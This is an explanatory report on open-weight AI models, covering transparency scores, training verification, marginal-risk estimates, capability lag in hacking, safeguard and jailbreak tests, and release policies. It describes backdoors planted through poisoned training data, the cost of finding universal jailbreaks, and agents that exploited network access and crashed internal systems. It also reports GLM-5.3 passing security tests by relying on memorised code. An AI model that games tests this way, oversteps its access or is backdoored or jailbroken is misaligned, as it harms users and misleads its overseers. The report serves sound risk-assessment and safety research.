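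All three outliers sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they want to know about its data and tests. That seems to explain the top scores better than published weights do. But thirteen companies are too few to separate the two influences, and Amazon, which the researchers also class as selling to businesses, scored only 39.

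The total scores obscure the contrast between the two camps because a point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for disclosing safety tests. The contrast appears in a topic-by-topic comparison of the three best-known open developers with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Topic | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 8% |
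| Training compute | 26% | 4% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 0% |
| Risks | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |

The open developers score higher on the model and the closed developers on their own conduct, but neither group gets full marks even in its stronger area. The 20% for training data comes from a single disclosure, the size of the dataset. Google scored one point out of five on risks. Of the thirteen companies, only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM released what others would need to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, so this omission weakens every benchmark result from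 both groups.

These scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Meta's best model is now closed, so the grouping has changed too. The indicators are less dated than the scores, and anyone judging a current model should look for a newer edition or apply the relevant indicators to it.

### Safety results that never appear

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent and concentrates on the developer column. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, credits Anthropic with leading the industry in transparency. Anthropic publishes its model specifications, which describe how its models should behave, and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had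 all published fuller safety frameworks, but some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A company can therefore publish a long framework without saying which results would have stopped a release.

Chinese developers often publish much less. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted specific results for a named model, on matters such as harmful output, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), but not general assurances about safety training. It found no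 safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

The 3.6% figure is easy to misuse. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, or 857 in total, so the count must include many minor or specialised models that few people would expect to come with a safety report. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show how much worse the Chinese record is. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding is more damaging because it doesn't depend on how many small models the total includes.

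Some American developers also fail to disclose this information, whether or not they publish their weights. Wan and colleagues gave Meta zero points for disclosure of the safeguards trained into Llama 4, and xAI, whose flagship model was closed, scored zero on both risks and safeguards.

Silence about incidents is even harder to interpret. Colville writes that many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy and that their technical papers are one of the few sources of information on what goes wrong. Those papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems. None reports an agent escaping from a properly secured test environment. This could mean that no agent escaped or that nobody published it. Outsiders can't tell which, so the record should say "none reported" rather than "none".

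DeepSeek went further than most developers in late 2026, when it published a report that names four kinds of systemic risk, including cybercrime and loss of human control, and sets out conditions for withholding weights. One of the conditions refers to a safety margin that DeepSeek documents internally, so outsiders can't check whether a given model met that condition.

### How much must a developer publish to be "open"?

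Some companies gain trust by calling a model open while withholding the parts that would let others check their work. Critics call this openwashing. It is easy to do because, as Stanford HAI explains, an AI model bundles software, data and learned parameters, and a company can release or withhold each one separately. Free software had less of this problem because its users had a settled vocabulary and mostly needed to read the licence.

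The published standards agree on weights and code but differ on data. The Open Source Initiative's definition accepts a detailed description in place of data that a developer can't lawfully share. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three classes, from lowest to highest: Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. Only Open Science requires a developer to release the training data along with the code and tooling. Stanford HAI has adopted Open Science as its own standard, though it would also accept a thoroughly documented and auditable account of the data.

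Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich set a stricter standard in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). They call a model "fully transparent" only if its developer publishes the weights, all or most of the training data, and the full code and documentation explaining how the model was made. They would accept a list of web addresses in place of the data only if others could use it to largely reconstruct the collection, and they rate such a list as weaker evidence because pages change and disappear.

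James Landay's remark that open weights amount to "open distribution" addresses the gap between these standards and common usage. He counts it as progress that people can download a model, run it privately and keep their data away from its maker, but they still can't see what the developer trained it on or why it behaves as it does. Landay argues that people need open source to know whether they can trust a model and build on it, and that almost every lab in America and China stops at open weights. He is right that being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to inspect it, but open weights may be enough for a hospital that only wants to keep patient records on its own machines.

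Fear of lawsuits is an understandable reason, besides secrecy, for developers to withhold training data. They scrape much of their text from the internet, including copyrighted and personal material. Once a dataset is public, anyone can search it for their own work and sue. A company that publishes nothing is harder to sue successfully, as Zingg and colleagues point out, so the law may penalise the more honest developer. Some projects respond by publishing most of their data and keeping the rest private, which lets them train on material whose owners would never agree to its publication. Users cannot examine the withheld part, though it may be small.

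The simplest defence against openwashing is to ignore the label and assess each component separately. Zingg and colleagues recommend doing this for weights, data and pipeline, and a careful reader would add the licence. Kimi K3 would then count as open on weights and open with qualifications on its licence.

### Did the published recipe produce the published model?

When a developer publishes everything, users can read the code and search the data, but they still can't readily tell whether that code and data produced the weights they downloaded. A dishonest developer could train on extra documents, leave them out of the published dataset and release the result as fully open. Zingg and colleagues build much of their argument on this gap.

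A handful of extra, poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hiding them in the published data might also work, because nobody can read trillions of words closely. If someone did find them, the developer could say that a stranger had planted them on a website it scraped. Many open projects also train on text that another company's closed model generated, so part of an otherwise open process is closed to inspection.

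Repeating the training and comparing the results fails as a check on what a developer discloses, because even an honest repeat ends with slightly different weights. The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and combines the pieces in an order that depends on the hardware, so different chips produce results that differ in the last digits, and a training run contains an enormous number of sums.

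In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for one small model. Their employer, Gensyn, wrote its own library of mathematical operations for the purpose. The library adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine. It always rounds after multiplying and again after adding, even on chips that can combine the two steps and round once. It turns numbers extremely close to zero into zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics chips discard them and other chips don't. Each random number depends only on a published seed and a position in a sequence. The training text also comes in one fixed order, so using more machines changes which machine handles a passage but not when the model learns from it.

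With all this in place, someone with an ordinary computer can audit the training:

1. Choose a training step and start from the model's recorded state just before it.
2. Rebuild the exact batch of text that the model learned from at that step.
3. Recompute the model's predictions, their errors and the resulting changes to the weights.
4. Compare the outcome with Gensyn's published record, bit for bit.

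If Gensyn had added an undisclosed document to that step, the recomputed weights would differ from the recorded ones. The comparison needs no tolerance for small differences, because hardware that runs the step correctly now produces exactly the same weights. Earlier verification methods could establish only that a training record was probably genuine, and they could miss a backdoor that depends on a few documents.

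Each successful check covers only one step. Replaying the whole run on a single ordinary machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to certify different steps until every step is covered. Only then would the audit prove that the final weights came from the declared data and code. Checking a sample of steps gives much weaker assurance than it might seem to, because a dishonest developer needs to cheat in only a few steps. It might still be caught, and Zingg and colleagues allow that even a slight risk of this might discourage cheating, but they worry about a false sense of security.

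A complete audit would prove only where the weights came from, not whether the data were fair or free of poisoning, or whether the model is safe to use. The audit tool covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most well-known models then go through further training that shapes their tone and which requests they refuse, and a developer could introduce a problem at that stage.

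The other obstacle is size. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 1,700 times as many, too many for an auditor's laptop to hold. Enforcing a fixed order of operations also slows training. Zingg and colleagues consider verifiable training workable for models of around a billion parameters but not yet efficient enough for frontier models. They also discuss training inside sealed hardware that certifies what it computed. Researchers have so far shown this approach to be practical only for small models and fine-tuning, and it would require users to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. For now, people who use a large open model must trust its developer about where it came from.

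Users of a closed model have to take more of its developer's claims on trust. They can send it requests, compare its scores on public tests with the advertised ones, and look for changes in its behavior that suggest the company has substituted another model. They can't inspect anything else unless the company grants auditors deeper access. The evidence available for checking a fully open model is also incomplete, but it is much better.

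### Three models filled in

OPEN-1B is a fully open model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 is an open-weight model with thin documentation, and Anthropic's Claude 4 is a closed model with a long system card. Qwen 3 and Claude 4 have successors, but they are easy to compare because Wan and colleagues checked both against the same indicators.

| Question | OPEN-1B | Qwen 3 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: weights | Public, with a saved copy every 100 steps | Public | Secret |
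| Model: basic information | Full description of the design | 3 of 4 indicators | 1 of 4 indicators |
| Model: training data | Whole pretraining dataset | Size, but not the contents | Neither size nor contents |
| Model: training code | Public | Not public | Not public |
| Model: link between data and weights | Anyone can recompute a step | No outside check | No outside check |
| Developer: risk tests at launch | No section of the paper covers them | None published | Published |
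| Developer: safeguards trained into the model | A base model, so little to report | None disclosed | Described, with results on how well they work |
| Developer: monitoring after release | Not possible on downloaded copies | 0 of 7 indicators | 4 of 7 indicators |

OPEN-1B has the best first column by a wide margin and almost nothing in the second. Those gaps hardly matter because a model that small could give an attacker very little help. The same gaps would be alarming in a model as capable as Kimi K3, so the developer column should count for more as capability rises.

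Anyone can download Qwen 3 and test it, which partly makes up for the gaps in Alibaba's disclosures about risk. CAISI and Anthropic's researchers did this with GLM-5.3, and a bank or university can run the tests that matter for its own use. But outsiders can only run these tests once the weights are public, too late to change the decision to release them. They also can't tell what Alibaba knew at launch.

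For Claude 4, by contrast, Anthropic answered several questions about risk before customers had access, and named outside parties that evaluated the model. Almost all of this is still Anthropic's own account, since the company didn't publish what others would need to repeat its risk tests. Customers can't fill the blanks in the model column themselves, because only Anthropic has the missing information.

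Which undisclosed information matters depends on who is choosing the model. A researcher who wants to trace a model's opinions to its training data can do so with OPEN-1B, but not with Qwen 3 or Claude 4. A clinic that must keep records on site could use Qwen 3 if it can afford to do the safety testing that Alibaba didn't publish. A company that wants evidence of risk testing before it adopts a powerful model will find more published about Claude 4, but should ask Anthropic which results an outsider has reproduced.

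## Measuring whether published weights add risk

Releasing a model that contains dangerous knowledge may add little risk if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or an older model. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They applied the approach to earlier studies of misuse and found that, for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

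### How to estimate marginal risk

The framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed begins with a specific threat and ends with a statement of the assumptions behind the answer. They discuss the benefits of open models separately. With the benefit to defenders included, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Name the threat: who attacks whom, by what means, and with how much skill and money.
2. Set the baseline, meaning the harm these attackers would do if the developer kept the weights private. They would still have search engines, textbooks, hired help and other models.
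3. Account for existing defences, such as software updates, backups and controls on dangerous materials, because these stop many attacks whatever model the attacker uses.
4. Estimate the added harm, which is the expected harm with the release minus the baseline.
5. Subtract the defensive benefit, which is the harm that defenders prevent because they have the model too.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says developers often skip the first step, which is to describe the attacker. Zhang wants them to record six things before testing begins: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is useless to an amateur working for a weekend may still help a well-funded group working for a year.

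The fourth step needs a comparison, and many tests don't make one. Zhang describes three common methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful help from the model, and uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much better people perform a task with the model. An uplift trial with a control group measures the baseline directly. An automated test gives only a score, and 40% on a set of hacking problems doesn't show how many of those problems an attacker could have solved without the model.

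### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose criminals who can run existing hacking tools, but can't write their own, make 1,000 serious attempts a year to hack mid-sized hospitals. Backups, updates and monitoring stop 98% of the attempts. The other 20 succeed and cost $5 million each. A developer is considering whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at both attacking and repairing software.

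| What is available (invented figures) | Successful attacks if only criminals used AI | Attacks that hospitals prevent with AI | Successful attacks left | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 20 | 0 | 20 | $100 million |
| An older open model | 48 | 6 | 42 | $210 million |
| The new model as well | 50 | 10 | 40 | $200 million |

If no comparable model exists, the release adds $100 million of damage a year. If criminals and hospitals already have the older model, the same release reduces damage by $10 million, because the hospitals gain from the new model's better repairs while the criminals already had almost everything they needed.

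The second calculation is correct, but the hospitals are still twice as badly off as they were before either model existed. Small additions can also build up. If ten releases each add four successful attacks a year, the total rises from 20 to 60, even though every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. This is a reason to calculate the risk twice, once against the models available today and once against those available on a fixed date in the past.

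Developers do reason from the current baseline. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer rates the model's knowledge of chemistry as comparable to that of other open-weight models and still at the level of publicly available science. It also finds no gain in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. The comparison with public science is more reassuring, because the comparison with other models becomes easier to pass each time a rival publishes a more dangerous one.

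The same arithmetic is much less useful for biological weapons. Hospitals suffer enough attacks for someone to estimate a yearly rate, but engineered pandemics have no such record. If one analyst thinks a release adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic and another thinks one in a million, their estimates of expected harm differ a hundredfold, so they could disagree about the release even if they agreed on every test result.

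### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline keeps moving because open models keep improving. Researchers usually describe this progress as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the lag in hacking abilities was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

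AISI got the two ends of this range from different tests. In one, it gave the models 70 short problems. A data analyst might solve some of them, while others call for more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each problem. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so a good result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The testers made no special effort to improve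 the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated those models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method. CAISI gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The measure of overall ability uses results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. By this method, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

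A single figure for the lag hides large differences between tasks. These are CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and two closed models that were already in existence when it came out:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
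| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for a web browser's engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the top on the science questions, so the test can no longer separate them. The gap between them is much wider on exploits. It is also wide on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private so that no model can have seen the answers in training.

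A model's memory of its training data can also distort hacking tests. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code played some part in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so such scores are less reliable for both open and closed models.

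GLM-5.3 came out in August, and later tests suggest that the lag stayed short. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI put it at about four months for hacking. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Irregular's tests also showed rapid progress. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of the firm's long, multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen at least once.

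Other results are less favorable to open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it beat GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models. The gap looks small on general work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on an index of economically useful tasks, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. "A few months behind" is a fair overall summary, but anyone judging a particular release needs the figure for the ability they are worried about.

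A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more dangerous the newer model is. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Two models four months apart can be very similar or very different, depending on whether such a jump came between them.

### Why both sides cite the short lag

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, like the head start Project Glasswing gave them. A short lag means they must hurry, and publishing a frontier model immediately would leave them no time.

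Supporters of open models take the same figure as proof that keeping one developer's weights private only delays the harm. Hedlin cites the narrowing gap to argue against an American ban.

The hospital example shows how both can be right. Suppose the older open model has not been released but will be in four months, whatever the developer does. If the developer publishes the new model now, successful attacks will run at 40 a year instead of 20 for those four months, adding about seven attacks and $33 million of damage. After that, the new model's release saves $10 million a year. An opponent of publishing can point to the $33 million, and a supporter can reply that the added harm ends after four months.

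The risk added by releasing a model's weights depends partly on how the model compares with others that attackers can already download. The lag between open and closed models doesn't measure this, though people use it as if it did. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the closed frontier, but it was also the most capable open-weight model for hacking that CAISI had tested, so its release could still add a good deal of risk.

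Price also matters, and a comparison of abilities alone would miss it. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on those networks, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Claude run, so its lower capability may not matter to them.

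### Do the safeguards hold?

Attackers can also misuse closed models, so the baseline for measuring added risk depends on how well closed labs' safeguards work. Several groups tested safeguards in 2026, and those on open models performed poorly.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, with Claude Opus 4.7 as a comparison. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in ability but refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

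CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, it refused none. Its refusals apparently depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work requested. This offers little protection, because a criminal has no reason to state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

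GLM-5.3 did no better. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on Claude with its safeguards running. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular also reported no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its attack scenarios.

All these tests used only prompts. Someone who downloads the weights can do more than write prompts, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The protections also differed in the comparison with Claude, because CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters on and the open ones without added filters. It did so because that is how each would reach a user. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 for others could add its own filters.

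FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested closed models only and found enormous differences among them. It measured what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. These are the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

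| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking alone; $58 for one that worked in every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI found no working attack, so the $14,000 is only a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one by random search. An expert might do better, since expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some of the models.

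Closed models therefore differ too much to serve as a single baseline. If anyone can get Grok 4.5 to do harmful work for $58, publishing an equally capable model adds much less risk than it would if every closed lab's safeguards matched those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It would still add some risk, because xAI can monitor its users, close accounts and fix the weakness. FAR.AI's figures also leave out the attacker's risk of being caught. FAR.AI believes that the weaker labs could fix every problem it found by adopting defences that other labs already use.

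### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing them with open and closed models.

Even the altered versions did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger protections. Wallace and colleagues concluded that, compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

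Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang reads the study as concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities, a starker summary than OpenAI's own, which used the word "marginally".

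The design is better than testing the model as shipped, because it tests what a hostile user could turn the model into. Comparing it with both closed and open models also makes it harder to choose a convenient baseline. But OpenAI could only try the techniques its researchers knew in 2025, and the weights will still be available when better techniques exist. The results also don't apply to today's open models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far more capable than gpt-oss, and each would need its own worst-case test.

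### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, because the weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. An alternative is to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training text for terms related to biological threats, used a second AI model to judge the matching documents, and removed the hazardous ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge.

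The filtered models did badly on those questions, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The protection largely held even when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier methods, which add safeguards after the main training, had failed more than ten times sooner.

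This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but it has two serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool, so filtering works best when the information is hard to find or the attacker doesn't know what to look for. The tested models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

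Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking because dangerous biology is fairly specialised. A model can explain photosynthesis, help a doctor interpret a blood test and write good software without being trained on papers about making a virus more transmissible. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how it could be exploited, and a model with that knowledge can often write the exploit. Removing every text that teaches such skills would ruin the model's ability to program, which is the main reason many customers want it. Models also get better at hacking by practising long programming tasks, and filtering their training text doesn't prevent that.

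Modular training tries to direct what a model learns from hazardous documents into a separate set of weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. A lab could train one model, keep the complete version for vetted researchers and release the reduced version to everyone. In July 2026 Anthropic cited its research on this method with AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI safety, as one promising way to make open-weight models safer, but Amodei's statement gives no results.

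An earlier study by Anthropic researchers and others, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), suggests why this might improve on filtering. It used a related method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as after a standard removal method. But the model was tiny by current standards, and biology is again an easier case than hacking. A developer can only remove hacking without removing programming if the model stores them separately, which is unlikely because they have so much in common.

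### What nobody has measured well

The defensive benefit is the weakest part of almost every estimate. AISI lists real advantages of open models, such as privacy and access for researchers, but doesn't quantify any of them. The best-known evidence about defence comes from single cases, such as Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model after the July break-in. Defenders in Project Glasswing used strong AI to find 10,000 vulnerabilities, but the model they used was closed.

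A fair trial would give each of several similar security teams an open model, a closed model with its normal restrictions, or a closed model with special access for trusted defenders. Researchers would count the flaws each team repaired as well as those it found. If trusted access worked as well as open weights, the security argument for publishing weights would be seriously weakened. The argument would be much stronger if most hospitals and small firms never qualified for trusted access.

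Tests before release have a limit that more money may not remove. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic had full access to Claude Opus 4.6 and had tested it extensively, but acknowledged the same month that it couldn't confidently rule out the model helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

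Real misuse is even harder to count, because nobody monitors downloaded copies. A simple tally of known cases would make closed models look worse, since misuse of an open model is usually discovered only if a victim notices the attack and an investigator can identify the model.

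## Deciding whether to publish weights

Tests can estimate how much risk a release would add, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. The proposed rules differ mainly in who has to prove what before a developer publishes the weights.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish by default | The developer | Only proof of harm stops a release | Copies stay in circulation; the developer can hold back its next model |
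| Publish only behind the frontier | The developer, though closed labs set the pace | A more capable closed model already exists | Copies stay in circulation, but defenders have had time to prepare |
| Publish by tier after testing | A company committee or outside evaluators | Test results in each area of danger | The developer can still open a model it wrongly held back, but can't recall one it wrongly published |
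| Give vetted researchers the weights | The developer, one applicant at a time | Who the applicant is and what the work requires | The developer can refuse new applicants, but one leak makes the model public |
| Keep the weights and give partners access | The developer | Test results, and trust in each partner | The developer cuts off access |

### Publishing by default

The signatories of the July 2026 letter come closest to this rule, since they want protections that respond to demonstrated harms. The rule takes little effort to follow and is right for most models. A small model that summarises emails, for example, does not need a committee's approval. Open models vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others.

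The rule works badly near the frontier because nobody acts until harm has appeared. It also undermines more careful developers. *Beyond the Binary* warns that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Licences don't solve this problem. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

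### Staying behind the frontier

OpenAI and Google publish some weights but keep their stronger models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss, for example, after trying to make it dangerous and finding that the resulting model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model. The reasoning is that if people have used a closed model for months without a disaster, an equally capable open model probably won't cause one either.

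A six-month trial of a closed model without incident is weaker evidence than it seems that publishing the weights of an equivalent model would be safe. During the trial, the closed model ran behind filters, and its developer could close the accounts of people who misused it. The trial shows that the model was tolerably safe under those conditions, which no longer apply once anyone can download an equivalent.

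The better argument for waiting is that defenders can use the time. If Z.ai had waited six months after Mythos Preview was announced in April, GLM-5.3 would have come out in October instead of August, and defenders would have had two more months to repair the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners were finding. But requiring models to trail the leader doesn't limit how dangerous they can be. A model six months behind the leader in 2028 may be far more capable than anything available today, and the rule would allow its release.

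Meta used to publish weights almost by default but has moved towards this rule. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta released the weights of Llama 4, then its most advanced series, without publishing an assessment of the models against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one. In April 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark closed, citing safety concerns. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open only in October, just after launching the more capable Muse Wonder as a closed product.

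These dates fit two explanations equally well. A company might hold a model back to limit misuse, until it had finished its tests and defenders had caught up, or to protect revenue, until it had something better to sell. Mark Zuckerberg's essay in favour of open AI appeared between the two closed launches, so his stated principles don't show which explanation is right.

Ben Brooks opposes holding open models back in this way. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, he argues against precautionary limits even on frontier models, though he accepts that their risks may be unfamiliar. James Landay's point that some behaviour appears only at large scale supports him, since it implies that researchers limited to older open models will study outdated problems. Andy Konwinski's objection to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier also applies,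 because a permanent lag keeps everyone else behind those companies. The rule also has limited reach, since it restrains only developers who choose to follow it.

The reply to Brooks, which starts from his own concession, is that tests before release are most likely to miss unfamiliar risks, and that a developer can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release. This seems to me a good argument for some delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay should be. Without a condition for ending it, the delay can easily become permanent. A tiered rule is an attempt to state that condition.

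### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy in the Transparency Center on its website, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported. The company says it remains committed to publishing weights, most of which it has released under the permissive MIT licence. The policy sets out how it will decide:

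1. DeepSeek assesses a model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as mass persuasion, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself.
2. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available through an API. The comparison gives the model a level from L1 to L3.
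3. Before any release of weights, it tests the model in all four areas with the filters on its servers switched off.
4. At L2 and L3 it carries out a "red-line analysis", which asks how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome the company considers unacceptable.
5. It decides separately whether to host the model and whether to publish the weights. Approval for hosting doesn't carry over.
6. If it publishes the weights, it adds a statement to the model card (the description that accompanies a release) explaining which risks it evaluated and why it went ahead.

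| Level | How the model compares in an area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment, including tests without filters |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Also a red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
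| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Also a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line; without it, the weights stay private |

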